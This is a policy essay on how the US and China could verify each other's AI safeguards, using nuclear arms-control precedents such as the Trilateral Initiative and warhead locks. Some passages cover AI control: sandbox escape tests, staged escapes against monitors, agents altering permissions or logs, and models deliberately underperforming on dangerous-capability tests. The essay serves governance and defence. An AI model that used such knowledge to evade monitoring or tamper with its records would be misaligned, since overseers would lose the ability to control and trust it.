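The other method is an information barrier, an instrument that measures a secret object, compares the result with an agreed threshold and shows only whether the object passed. The best-tested example comes from the Trilateral Initiative, which the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began in 1996. Unlike the American and Russian laboratories' exchange on warhead safety, the initiative was meant for checking, and would have let the IAEA monitor plutonium that the two countries no longer needed for weapons, including intact warhead parts.

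The IAEA insisted on reaching "credible and independent conclusions", while each state had to keep its weapon designs from the agency. The partners considered every available way of measuring plutonium. Shea (2001), in *Report on the Trilateral Initiative*, writes that each one could have revealed secrets if inspectors had seen the raw data. Shea ran the agency's office for the project. The partners therefore designed an instrument to answer three questions about a closed container:

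1. Does it contain plutonium?
2. Is the plutonium weapons-grade?
3. Is there more of it than an agreed mass?

Detectors inside the instrument picked up gamma rays, which show the type of plutonium, and neutrons, which show the mass. Inspectors saw only a green light for yes or a red light for no. The instrument switched off if anyone opened it. American scientists showed a similar system to a Russian delegation, and *The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration* records that the delegation chose which sample to measure again. Letting the other side choose makes it harder for the hosts to prepare a result in advance.

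The project showed that an instrument can check a fact about a secret object without revealing the object. According to Mayhew's *Verification Is Possible* (2021), American and Russian scientists tested the prototype as late as 2010, and the tests satisfied Russian security officials. But the partners had a method only for plutonium, and neither government ever used it to submit plutonium for checking. In 2002 both governments declared the study complete. Talks to put it into practice were planned but never took place, according to *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative* (2014), a seminar report from VCDNP, a research center in Vienna. The partners also had not settled who would pay (one unofficial estimate was $10 million a year) or when plutonium would count as permanently out of military use.

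The hardest problem left open was authentication, or how each side can know that the instrument works as claimed. The inspected country had to build the instrument itself to be sure that it would not leak secrets. The IAEA then had to make sure that the country hadn't wired the green light to stay on. If the agency had supplied the instrument, the country would have examined it by undisclosed methods. Mayhew notes that the country might then have rejected it without giving a reason, or never returned it.

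Part of the answer was to give the IAEA reference samples, some of which should pass and some fail. A crudely rigged instrument would show green for a sample that should fail, but a more carefully rigged one might give correct results during the test and false ones afterwards. The partners agreed to design, build and test the equipment together, but the project ended before they finished.

The Trilateral Initiative also let each country decide which plutonium to submit. The instrument could show what was in a container, but not whether the country had more plutonium elsewhere.

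An information barrier suits yes-or-no duties. For AI, it could report whether a training run has a route to the internet, but the owner could program the software to report falsely, whereas plutonium gives off gamma rays whatever its owner wants. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) makes the related point that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that experts can validate independently, and that AI has no comparable way to detect harmful outcomes before they happen.

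### Declarations and national audits

Researchers have proposed many ways to check AI agreements. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 of the most promising ways to check limits on research, and *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for agreements. Much of this work is about finding AI chips and limiting what developers do with them. Checking a pledge on safeguards is a different problem, because a developer can stay within a limit on chips and still have terrible security.

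The same caution applies to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed account of how the checks could fit together. This RAND working paper, which has not been formally peer reviewed, describes six largely independent layers of verification. The layers deal with rules on large-scale computing and do not necessarily cover a company's general cybersecurity, though some of their methods would help there.

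The least intrusive check is a published declaration, in which each government describes its rules, the developers they cover and any changes. A declaration reveals only what the government chooses to reveal, and it can leave out a laboratory or describe a rule that staff ignore. It is still useful if it is precise, because somebody can later prove it false. For example, one unapproved copy of a model would disprove "two people approve every copy". A vague claim such as "access is suitably restricted" would be very hard to disprove. Some developers already publish such descriptions, but the US and Chinese governments do not exchange them.

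A national audit goes further without showing the rival the details of the safeguards. A country's own auditors examine its developers' safeguards in full, and the rival receives a summary of how many developers they audited, which standard they used, how many developers failed and how long repairs took. A summary that reported some failures would probably be more convincing than one that reported none.

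The rival would still have to trust auditors whose government could tell them what to find. An auditor who depends on the company's fees also has a reason to be lenient. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) discusses alternatives to having the audited company pay, and grades audits by how much assurance they give. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a four-level scale whose top level includes short-notice inspections, destructive tests of sample hardware and monitoring designed to detect active deception. The scale's designers consider that level "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". Simpler audits exist, and some laws and the White House accord call for them, but no government shares the results with a rival under a pledge like this one.

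### Evaluators who work inside the company

An auditor usually sees a company that has prepared for the audit. An evaluator who works there for months can also see what staff do when an alert arrives at night, or when a safeguard is about to delay a release.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for AI companies to host outside evaluators and committed his own company to doing so. Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to do the same. These companies' promises cover their own offices and don't let any foreign government see inside.

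How useful such evaluators are depends on what they may look at. METR's six-day investigation at OpenAI, for instance, did not cover how the company had handled the warnings. A longer stay would help if the evaluators could choose their own questions. Even then, a company could give its riskiest work to a team the evaluators did not know about. Evaluators who need the company's goodwill to stay might also soften their reports.

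This method reveals far more than an audit summary does. An evaluator with broad access could leak training methods, so foreign spies would have good reason to recruit evaluators. Evaluators from the developer's own country would do little to convince the rival government. Both governments might accept evaluators from a third country, but each would have to let them into companies it is trying to protect from foreigners.

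### Attack tests

A team that both sides accept could try to break the safeguards. It might try to steal a file from where a developer keeps its weights, or reach the internet from inside a sandbox. The developer could replace the weights with a file of random numbers of the same size, so a successful theft wouldn't expose the real ones.

A failed test attack is better evidence than a policy document, although it shows only that this team did not get in this time. A full report of a successful attack would show others how to break in. The team should therefore give the details to the developer and tell the rival only whether the site passed, much as the plutonium instrument showed a pass or fail result without the measurement behind it. Team members will remember any weaknesses they find, so the developer should fix these before the team leaves.

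The host could cheat by preparing one well-guarded site for the test, so the team should choose the place and time. The rival might also suspect the team of not trying hard. To guard against this, somebody could plant a few known flaws, similar to the reference samples in the Trilateral Initiative, and a team that missed them would lose credibility. The same team could test a developer's monitoring by staging escapes, then tell the rival only whether the score reached an agreed minimum.

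Developers already hire outside specialists to attack their systems, but no such team serves both Washington and Beijing. Hardware security researchers also told Baker and colleagues that chip companies rarely ask leading research laboratories to stress-test their products.

### Records that nobody can quietly change

A tamper-evident log makes later changes to a record visible. It uses hashes, strings of a few dozen characters that a computer calculates from a file. Changing a single letter of the file produces a completely different hash. Each entry in the log includes the hash of the entry before it, so altering an old entry changes every later hash. If the developer sends its rival the newest hash every day, the rival learns practically nothing about the log's contents, but the hash will no longer match the log if anyone changes an earlier entry. Inspectors who later read a few entries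 at the developer's site can use these hashes to check whether anyone has changed them.

The log cannot show that an entry was true when somebody wrote it. In July, a log of this kind would have exposed any agent that edited an existing record, but not one that wrote a false record. A developer could also leave some machines out of the log. The technique is old, inexpensive and common among programmers, so two governments could adopt it quickly if they agreed on which events to record.

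### Proof from the machine itself

Remote attestation lets a computer prove to someone far away what software it is running. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip, which can use the key to sign messages, though nobody should be able to read it. When the machine starts, the chip computes a hash of the software the machine loads. The rival sends a random number, and the chip signs the hash together with that number, so that the developer cannot reuse an old answer. If the hash matches that of a program both sides have approved, the rival can tell, without seeing the weights or the data, that the machine has loaded that program.

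Baker and colleagues would extend this to certificates in which a chip confirms which code and data produced a model or its answers. Programmers have already built a limited version. The same hardware might show that every copy of a model's weights is encrypted and that only chips with the same protections can decrypt it. That would come closer than any other method to checking an AI safeguard from abroad.

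All this depends on the chip, and rivals have little reason to trust each other's chips. China would have to believe that an American designer had not kept a way around the protections, and the United States would have to believe the same of a Chinese manufacturer. The security record so far is also discouraging. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. Intel has reported that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's related technologies in 2024.

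Manufacturers often cannot repair such flaws after a chip has left the factory. Replacing 4 million of Nvidia's H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Attestation also covers only the machines that take part, and even a perfect proof that a monitor is running would not show that it works well.

Separate devices could avoid some of these problems. Baker and colleagues describe network taps, which record samples of the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure the chips' power use. A tap could help show whether a training run was communicating with something it should not reach, and power readings could help show whether a developer was still training after promising to pause.

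Power readings are too imprecise to catch small violations. In a data center that uses 100 megawatts, a 5 percent error is 5 megawatts, enough to run about 3,600 chips if each chip and its cooling needs 1.4 kilowatts.

The devices also bring back the authentication problem, since the developer may fear that a device hides a microphone and the rival may fear that its meter is rigged. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides use the same simple, openly published design and take apart a random sample of the devices. Precise monitoring could require one device per chip, or millions in total. The paper concludes that cheaters could probably get around both the chip-based methods and the separate devices until researchers make substantial progress.

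### Visits, and how many sites to inspect

Reciprocal visits need no new technology. Inspectors can trace cables, watch two people approve a copy, or ask staff to stop a run and time how long it takes. But they also see the layout, the routines and the faces of the people with access, even when the host uses managed access and escorts them throughout, as hosts have done in nuclear arms control for decades. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes inspections of suspect sites and lists leaks of sensitive information among the risks of its plan.

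*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates physical inspection as usable now but notes that it is labor-intensive and cannot be continuous. A host can tighten its safeguards before inspectors arrive and relax them after the visit. Remote video intrudes less on privacy, since *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) considers it intrusive mainly during setup. The paper also proposes using checks on exported chips to test methods for later agreements. The United States and China do not yet inspect each other's AI sites.

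Inspectors would not have to visit every site. Suppose a country has 20 sites, 3 of them deficient, and inspectors choose 5 at random. The chance that all three deficient sites are among the 15 they skip is 15/20 × 14/19 × 13/18, or about 40 percent, so they have about a 60 percent chance of finding at least one. If they inspect 10, the chance of missing all three is 10/20 × 9/19 × 8/18, and the chance of finding at least one rises to about 89 percent.

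This calculation assumes that inspectors recognize every deficiency they see. The Norwegian team's experience suggests that they would not. If they recognized only half, their chances would be much worse:

| Sites inspected, out of 20 | Inspectors recognize every deficiency | Inspectors recognize half |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60 percent | 34 percent |
| 10 | 89 percent | 59 percent |
| 20 | 100 percent | 88 percent |

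It also assumes a complete list of sites. If the government had left the three deficient sites off its list, the inspectors could visit every listed site and find nothing. The government also must not learn which sites the inspectors have chosen early enough to make repairs. When these conditions hold, inspectors who chose a new random sample of five sites each year would have about a 94 percent chance of finding a lasting problem within three years.

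Baker and colleagues point out that a careful cheater will use whichever route is least likely to be discovered. If inspectors would catch a violation at a listed site 89 percent of the time and one at a hidden site 10 percent of the time, the cheater will use a hidden site. Beyond a certain point, another visit to a listed site is less useful than searching for hidden ones.

### Whistleblowers and intelligence

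People are often the best source for finding what a government has left off its list. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google named 1,254 for its Gemini models. If each of 287 people had an independent 1 percent chance of reporting a violation, the chance that at least one did would be 94 percent. If only 10 people knew, it would be less than 10 percent. A cheater would therefore tell few people and choose them for loyalty. Developers may also need fewer people as AI takes over more of their work.

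Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees confidentially read what their employer has declared and regularly meet inspectors in person. If every employee had these meetings, the company could not tell from them who had reported something. This would suit safeguards well, because most employees notice whether a security rule affects their daily work. Inspectors could also interview staff, though some people lie well. Baker and colleagues mention that better lie detectors might help but do not recommend developing them, because governments could abuse them.

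Whistleblowers may reveal more than the violation, so an agreement would have to limit what they could discuss. A government could also send false whistleblowers to mislead its rival. Ordinary whistleblower programs exist, but an employee in either country who described a laboratory's security to the other government today might well be prosecuted for espionage.

Each side's intelligence agencies already watch the other's AI industry, and they do not need permission to do so. The IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from national intelligence agencies. But American analysts wrongly concluded that Iraq was still pursuing forbidden weapons. They relied almost entirely on presumption, because they expected a skilled concealer to leave no evidence.

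Spying is a particularly poor way to check safeguards against theft. An agency that breaks into a developer's network to see whether the weights are safe could also take them. If the developer keeps its pledge well, the agency will not get in and will learn little. Intelligence gathering is more useful for finding a hidden data center or a training run during a promised pause. Even then, a government that publishes its evidence may show its rival which source to shut off.

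### Which controls a rival could check

The table gives a rough judgment of the best check for each control, given what the check would show and what it would expose. "None" means no known method would give a rival reasonable confidence without exposing what the control is meant to protect.

| Control | Best available check | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two people approve every copy of the weights | Tamper-evident log and staff interviews | Both methods exist; the governments would have to agree to use them |
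| No unrecorded copies of the weights | None | Nobody can prove that a copy does not exist somewhere else |
| Weights encrypted while the model runs | Remote attestation | Limited versions exist, on chips that a rival may not trust |
| Limits on outgoing data | Attack test with a dummy file | Possible once both sides accept a team |
| No route to the live internet during training | Attack test at a site the team chooses | Possible once both sides accept a team |
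| Agents cannot change their permissions, logs or monitor | Attack test and tamper-evident log | Possible once both sides accept a team |
| Monitoring that catches dangerous actions | Staged escapes with a pass-or-fail score | Possible, but weak evidence about new kinds of escape |
| A way to stop every run | Surprise drill during a visit | Possible, but only for runs that the developer has listed |
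| Careful human approval | Planted requests that a careful person would refuse | Possible inside a company; harder for a rival to arrange |
| Screening of staff for loyalty | None | Names and personal files would help a rival recruit spies |
| Safeguards on undeclared internal models | None | A whistleblower or spy might reveal one, but silence proves little |
| A long pause in large-scale training | Power readings, whistleblowers and intelligence | Agencies can look now; suitable sensors still need development |
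| Not publishing a dangerous model's weights | Watching public download sites | Works now, except for private sharing |
| Improvement "as it deems necessary" | None | Compliance depends on what officials privately believe |

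## Sharing safeguards with a rival

Inspectors cannot tell a government how carefully its rival screens staff or guards undeclared models. But the government can make the rival more likely to do both well by sharing what it knows about how to do them. Article 1 does not call for such help, though the United States had described its weapon locks to the Soviet Union almost nine years before the two countries signed the agreement.

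### Why a state might help its rival

A state has a selfish reason to help its rival adopt safeguards, because it suffers from the rival's accidents too. In the earlier example, a state acting alone declines a safeguard that costs it 1.3 units a year, because it would gain only 1.0. Its rival would gain 0.6 without paying anything. Suppose that much of the cost lies in working out how to build the safeguard, and the rival explains how. If this cuts the cost to 0.9, the state will adopt the safeguard for its own sake. The rival then gains 0.6 a year and needs no inspectors, because the state no longer has a reason to cheat.

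Help of this kind can therefore replace some verification, but it may also strengthen the rival. Suppose the same explanation slightly improves the rival's AI models and adds half a percentage point a year to the helper's chance of losing the technological race. With the same figures as before, the helper loses 0.6 a year from this added risk, and it gains nothing by sharing.

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) argues that, with AI, the United States may again want to keep a competitor safer to protect itself, as it did with permissive action links (PALs), the coded locks on nuclear weapons. But it warns that Washington could improve Chinese AI in the process.

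### Four nuclear cases

In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, asked why the United States shared safety and security technology with some nuclear rivals and withheld it from others, even though an accident in any of them could have harmed the United States. He used archives and 20 interviews to study four cases.

From 1961 to 1963, the Americans shared the idea of PALs with the Soviets but no hardware. John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described PALs in a public speech in December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis. American scientists also discussed them with Soviet colleagues at the Pugwash conferences, unofficial meetings of scientists on nuclear dangers. Early PALs were simple enough that a good engineer who had heard the idea could probably design one. Moscow learned that American weapons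 had locks, but not the codes or how to bypass them, and Washington did not have to let any Soviet visitor near a warhead.

China asked for PALs in the 1990s and did not get them. By then the American locks were far more complex and were built deep into the warhead. Explaining how to fit one could reveal something about the design of American warheads, and the Chinese would have had to discuss the design of their own. Weapons laboratories in the two countries began regular exchanges only in 1994. In 1999 a House committee under Christopher Cox accused China of stealing American warhead designs, and the exchanges ended. After that, an American official who wanted to help Beijing with nuclear safety would have had to defend that help in public.

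In the third of Ding's cases, which runs from Pakistan's nuclear tests in 1998 to 2003, the United States gave Pakistan some help. Washington worried that extremists might get hold of a Pakistani weapon, especially after the attacks of September 2001. It provided basic aid for guarding the weapons but withheld PALs. Pakistani officials also worried that an American lock might contain a hidden switch that would let Washington disable the arsenal in a war. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was another obstacle. It does not recognize Pakistan as a nuclear-weapon state, and it forbids the United States to help countries without that status make nuclear weapons. American lawyers therefore had to worry that any improvement to a Pakistani warhead might violate the treaty.

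Cooperation went furthest with Russia, from 1994 to 2007. Under the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange, American and Russian weapons scientists worked together on storing and monitoring nuclear material and on protecting warheads from accidents and theft. They agreed on security guidelines beforehand, and exchanged procedures and general techniques but not the designs of particular weapons. Many of these scientists already knew each other. In 1988 each country had let the other's specialists measure a nuclear explosion at its test site, and the laboratories had kept in touch after the Soviet Union broke up.

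Ding concludes that rivals can share a simple safeguard by explaining the concept, but that sharing a complex one takes long contact between their technical people. Engineers know much that they never write down, such as which tests give misleading results and which parts tend to fail. To teach this, they have to learn what the other side needs without demanding its secrets, and they need practice at judging how much they may say. Two groups who have never worked together can't learn to do this during a crisis.

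### Does contact explain the difference?

Ding's explanation fits all four cases, but others fit some or all of them too.

| Case | What Washington shared | Earlier technical contact | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1961–63 | The idea of a simple PAL | Thin and mostly unofficial | A very large arsenal aimed at America |
| China, 1990–99 | No PALs | Little between weapons laboratories | A smaller arsenal; sanctions after the Tiananmen killings of 1989; spying accusations |
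| Pakistan, 1998–2003 | Basic protection, no PALs | Very little | A small arsenal; treaty limits; distrust |
| Russia, 1994–2007 | Complex safety and security methods | Regular laboratory contact | A very large arsenal in a weakened state |

The record supports Ding's argument, because hostility alone explains it poorly. The United States shared the idea of PALs with the Soviet Union during one of the most dangerous periods of the Cold War, but refused to share PALs with China when relations were much calmer.

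The size of the danger is a better competing explanation. The two countries that received help with locks or other advanced safeguards were the Soviet Union and its successor, Russia, and theirs was the only foreign arsenal that could have destroyed the United States several times over. Washington may have worked hardest to prevent the accidents it feared most. This explanation accounts for all four outcomes without reference to scientists.

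Contact between scientists may be a result of cooperation between their governments as well as a cause. Governments let their scientists meet when they want to work together and can refuse visas when they don't. The Russian laboratories had contacts in 1994 partly because both governments had permitted them.

Four cases are too few to tell which of these explanations is right. Suppose a researcher considers ten possible yes-or-no causes, each with an independent 50 percent chance of matching the outcome of any one case. The chance that at least one of them matches all four cases is about 48 percent. Ding's argument has more support than such a match, because archives and interviews can show what officials were worried about when they made a decision. Even so, a fifth case could considerably change how plausible each explanation seems.

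Later events suggest that contact is not enough. After two decades of joint nuclear security work with the United States, Russia ended most of it at the end of 2014, as relations collapsed over Ukraine. China and the United States opened a nuclear security center outside Beijing about ten years ago, but NTI (2026), an American group that works to reduce nuclear dangers, says that strategic competition has since derailed official cooperation on nuclear security.

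But unofficial work can continue when official work stops. Brandt and Hecker's *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (2023) describes a Stanford program with Chinese nuclear experts that ran from 2014 to 2020, long after the Cox report. It drew on older relationships between scientists, and its topics included security against nuclear and radiological terrorism, a danger that neither government blamed on the other. NTI and two Chinese organizations held another expert meeting at the Beijing center in July 2026.

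In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, Hecker (2026) writes that American and Chinese scientific cooperation began with the political opening of the early 1970s, and that nuclear cooperation followed soon afterwards. China was then a latecomer "eager to learn", and the United States led in every field. So American and Chinese nuclear scientists had long been in contact by 1990, but mostly over research, power plants and civil safety. If Ding is right, the contact has to be between people who know about the safeguard in question.

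The mechanism Ding describes is plausible, and contact is probably necessary for sharing complex safeguards even if it does not make governments willing to share them. A government can easily start such contact long before it decides whether to share anything, but it can't make up for years without contact later. RAND makes the same case for meeting Chinese AI specialists now, even if the meetings do little more than restate points of agreement.

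### When a safer weapon is a readier weapon

American officials had another reason to withhold PALs from Pakistan. They feared that Pakistan would keep its weapons at higher readiness if it had better control over them, and that the total risk would rise.

Even a lock that works well can raise the total risk of unauthorized use if it leads a country to keep more weapons ready. Suppose a country keeps 10 weapons ready for use, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of unauthorized use. The total risk is about 1 in 1,000. A good lock cuts the risk for each weapon by 80 percent, to 1 in 50,000. If the country then feels safe enough to keep 60 weapons ready, the total rises to about 1.2 in 1,000. The lock reduces the total only if the country keeps fewer than 50 weapons ready.

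Withholding a lock does not necessarily keep weapons at low readiness, however. Pakistani officials have since said that Pakistan developed its own code locks, though outsiders can't confirm this. If it did, the American refusal only delayed the locks, and Washington lost a chance to influence how well they worked.

For AI, the objection is that making systems safer also makes them more usable. RAND compares safety methods to seatbelts and brakes, which might let Chinese organizations "drive faster and more dangerously". A hospital or an army that distrusts AI agents will give them little to do. If a safeguard cuts the rate of serious errors from 1 in 1,000 tasks to 1 in 10,000, and users then give the agents 20 times as many tasks, the number of serious errors doubles. Users may also give agents tasks in which an error does more damage.

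The objection is strongest for military AI. A commander may be holding back a system because it is unreliable, and a modest improvement could lead the commander to deploy it while it could still start a crisis. The objection is weaker for commercial agents, which developers in both countries already sell. OpenAI's and Anthropic's incidents in 2026 show that developers do not wait for good safeguards before giving agents a lot to do. A rival that would use the technology anyway is less dangerous with safeguards. Taken far enough, the objection would also imply that a government should not improve its own safeguards.

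Some safeguards barely make a system more usable. For example, a working way to stop every run does not make an agent better at its job. Better protection for model weights doesn't either, though a government that spies on its rival may not want to help that rival protect its weights.

### What would a "PAL for AI" be?

The phrase "PAL for AI" suggests a single safeguard that a leading country could describe to everyone without losing anything. The early PAL was unusually well suited to sharing because it worked on many kinds of weapon, did not add to their explosive power, and was simple enough that a country could build its own from a general description.

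Much AI safety work does not meet these conditions. RAND identifies several ways it can also make a model more capable or useful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly, can teach the model to respect freedom or to follow Communist Party ideology. A developer could train a model to carry out cyberattacks by using a test that measures whether it can help with them. Research into how models work internally is meant to show whether they are safe, but in a few cases it has also inspired more efficient designs. Those designs would be particularly useful to Chinese developers, who have trouble getting advanced chips.

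Applied to AI, Ding's distinction between simple and complex safeguards gives a rough sorting:

| How a safeguard could reach a rival | Examples | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Through publication | Two people approve every copy of the weights; logs that show later changes; a run stops by default after a serious alert | Knowing the rule hardly helps anyone to break it |
| Through working contact | Checking that a sandbox is closed; staging escapes; testing for dangerous abilities; building devices for verification | Much depends on skill and on how each developer's systems work |
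| Not safely | Detailed test questions about weapons; the exact triggers of a monitor; network plans; training methods; access to the strongest models | Sharing exposes the model or its defenses, or adds to the rival's abilities |

Developers have already published much of what belongs in the top row. OpenAI has described how Control Room works, and Anthropic has explained its new instruction to models about internet access. A Chinese developer can copy these measures without anyone's permission, much as Soviet engineers could use McNaughton's speech. A government dialogue about such measures mainly gives officials a reason to notice them.

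Publishing a description of an AI safeguard carries a risk that McNaughton did not have to consider with warhead locks. The description may end up in the data that developers use to train later models, so an AI agent may know how developers usually watch for escapes. Developers should therefore publish rules that still work when the agent knows them, and withhold weak points and the details of monitoring.

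Methods in the middle row are harder to pass on in writing. A developer who read the list of tests that OpenAI's agents had failed, for instance, would not have learned to look for a message board inside a software service. An engineer who had dealt with the July attack could explain which alerts people dismissed and why, and answer questions about another company's sandbox. Ding thinks long contact matters for this kind of knowledge. American and Chinese AI researchers have an advantage over the nuclear scientists here, since they read each other's papers and attend the same conferences. But the people who publish research often don't run security or answer alerts.

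Tests for dangerous abilities can fall in either of the lower two rows. Two developers could discuss how many experts should review a test, or how to stop a model from deliberately doing badly on it, without sharing the questions. Detailed questions about making a pathogen more dangerous might help someone do it.

The rival also has to be willing to use what it receives. Pakistan's fear of a hidden switch would apply to any monitoring software that one government gave another. Encryption has faced a similar problem. After leaks in 2013, cryptographers concluded that the US National Security Agency had planted a weakness in a method for generating random numbers that American and international standards had adopted. By contrast, when the American government wanted a new encryption standard in the late 1990s, it held an open competition, published the candidates, and invited cryptographers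 everywhere to attack them. It chose a design by two Belgians, and organizations around the world still use it. A rival can trust a published design more easily because its own engineers can study it and build it themselves.

Sharing safeguards with China is a separate question from giving it access to the strongest models, which the United States is not doing for now. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software flaws, and gave selected organizations access so that they could repair their systems. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) reports that the program grew to 150 organizations in 15 countries but included no Chinese organizations. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. Access might have helped Chinese institutions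 defend themselves, but attackers can use the same model to find flaws to exploit.

### What to discuss, and with whom

Specialists who favor talks disagree about how technical the talks should be. RAND suggested in January 2025 that it might be safer to avoid technical cooperation and instead discuss ways of managing risk, thresholds for dangerous behavior, and how to run a safety institute. The United States could also learn from such talks, since all three of China's regulations on AI systems at the time required some reporting of incidents, while American officials were still debating how to set up such a scheme.

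RAND mostly rejects a common argument against its caution, that China's skilled researchers will discover the same methods anyway. It accepts that secrecy may only delay them, but thinks a lead of even a few months could matter if progress speeds up.

*A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) proposes going further into technical matters. In Sheehan's approach, "AI safety in parallel", each country would act on AI risks because it considers this essential to its own security, whatever the other does, and talks would help both do it better. He thinks sharing ways to test for dangerous new abilities, such as designing pathogens or evading human control, would be among the most useful results. If this proved too risky, the two sides could discuss broader approaches to testing. He points out that the next advance in testing could come from China.

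Sheehan's suggested rule for choosing topics is that Americans should probably want even adversaries to adopt a technique that makes a model 25 percent safer and only 2 percent more capable. The rule is sensible, but the two percentages measure different things. Suppose the rival has a 4 percent chance of a serious accident each year, and such an accident would do the United States 60 units of harm. Making the rival's models 25 percent safer cuts that chance by one point and prevents an average of 0.6 units of harm a year. Suppose also that losing the race to the rival would do 120 units of harm. If a 2 percent more capable rival adds 0.1 points to America's yearly chance of losing, the expected harm is only 0.12 units a year, and sharing is clearly worthwhile. If it adds 0.5 points, the expected harm is 0.6 units, which cancels the gain. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth,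 and officials who fear China more will guess higher.

Sheehan expects another benefit from talks. If neither government knows what the other is doing about safety, each will assume that the other is doing nothing. American experts can't take a Chinese official's word that his country tests for a given danger, but after a few hours of detailed questions they can usually tell whether he and his colleagues have thought about it seriously. Their answers would be evidence of competence but not of compliance, because a government may decide not to pay for a safeguard that its experts understand well.

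MacCarthy and Schonander broadly agree with Sheehan and offer a fuller agenda. Talks would begin with the risks that AI could be used for cyberattacks, help someone with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, or make errors that badly damage infrastructure. The two sides would exchange methods for testing models before release and for keeping them inside safe environments. They could also discuss how to make open-weight models more secure, since nobody has solved that problem. But they should not discuss whether China should restrict such models, because Beijing would see that as an attempt to hold back its industry.

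They and Sheehan want to keep export controls on chips out of the talks. If China offered better safeguards in return for more chips, it would have a reason to hold back on safety until it received the chips. Keeping the two subjects apart may be hard, because any detailed discussion of encrypting weights while they are in use would soon turn to chips.

Others want the talks to achieve more. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that constrain China's AI development and, modestly, America's. Paul Triolo wants the two governments to set limits on activities such as AI-enabled cyber operations and model theft. MacCarthy and Schonander think both proposals expect too much at this stage. The governments could still make binding promises after sharing methods, and would probably draft them better if they understood each other's safeguards. But sharing methods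 does not oblige either country to apply what it learns.

The choice of delegates matters as much as the agenda. When American and Chinese officials discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, the United States sent mostly technical experts and China sent political and foreign-policy officials, so the conversation turned to politics and trade. MacCarthy and Schonander want both sides to send technical experts along with officials senior enough to act on what they hear. If Ding is right about contact, the same experts should also attend later meetings.

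### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

The current talks go back to the Beijing summit of May 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the two countries would agree on best practices for keeping AI models from nonstate actors. China's foreign ministry confirmed on 19 May that the leaders had agreed that the two governments would hold a dialogue on AI. Keeping models from nonstate actors is a promising reason to share safeguards, because both governments want to do it and neither has to admit that it fears the other.

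The American account of what followed comes from a White House fact sheet released late on 25 September, after Xi's visit to Washington. According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), the fact sheet announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next meeting by November, and a channel for incidents. It also said both sides had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". It left unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel and what the two governments would have to tell each other.

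The Chinese account is similar but plainer, and does not use the American term. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported on 26 September that the two countries had agreed to set up a dialogue on "artificial intelligence", hold the next round in November, and establish a channel for AI-related incidents.

The November meeting would be the "next" one because, by the Chinese government's account, the two countries had already held a dialogue on AI. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported on 21 September that teams from the two countries had discussed AI while meeting for trade consultations. Three days later, a Commerce Ministry spokesman called this their first dialogue on AI and said it took place under the economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

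Trade talks are an awkward place to discuss safeguards. The same negotiators deal with tariffs and farm purchases, so either side can easily treat a safety measure as something to trade. Experts in AI containment or model testing are also unlikely to work for a commerce ministry or the Treasury, though both governments could bring them along.

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent gave the clearest American statement so far of the dialogue's purpose. He said that Washington expected "to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he also expected the two sides to share ways of keeping human judgment in command. He said that the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings and that the meeting in Shenzhen later that month would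 advance it. The exchange of testing methods would belong in the middle row of the table, among the subjects that need repeated working contact. In the reported remarks, Bessent did not mention the theft of weights, or models that a company uses internally and never releases.

These were American expectations, and Beijing has not published a matching list. The Shenzhen understanding on human control, as Bessent described it, did not cover exchanging testing methods.

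News coverage up to 26 November contains no report of the round both governments had scheduled for that month. It may have taken place quietly, or the governments may have counted talks in Shenzhen as the next round. Beijing announces some meetings of this kind promptly, though. A working group on farm trade met in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, and the Commerce Ministry announced the meeting the next day, according to Global Times' *1st meeting of agricultural working group under China-US Board of Trade*.
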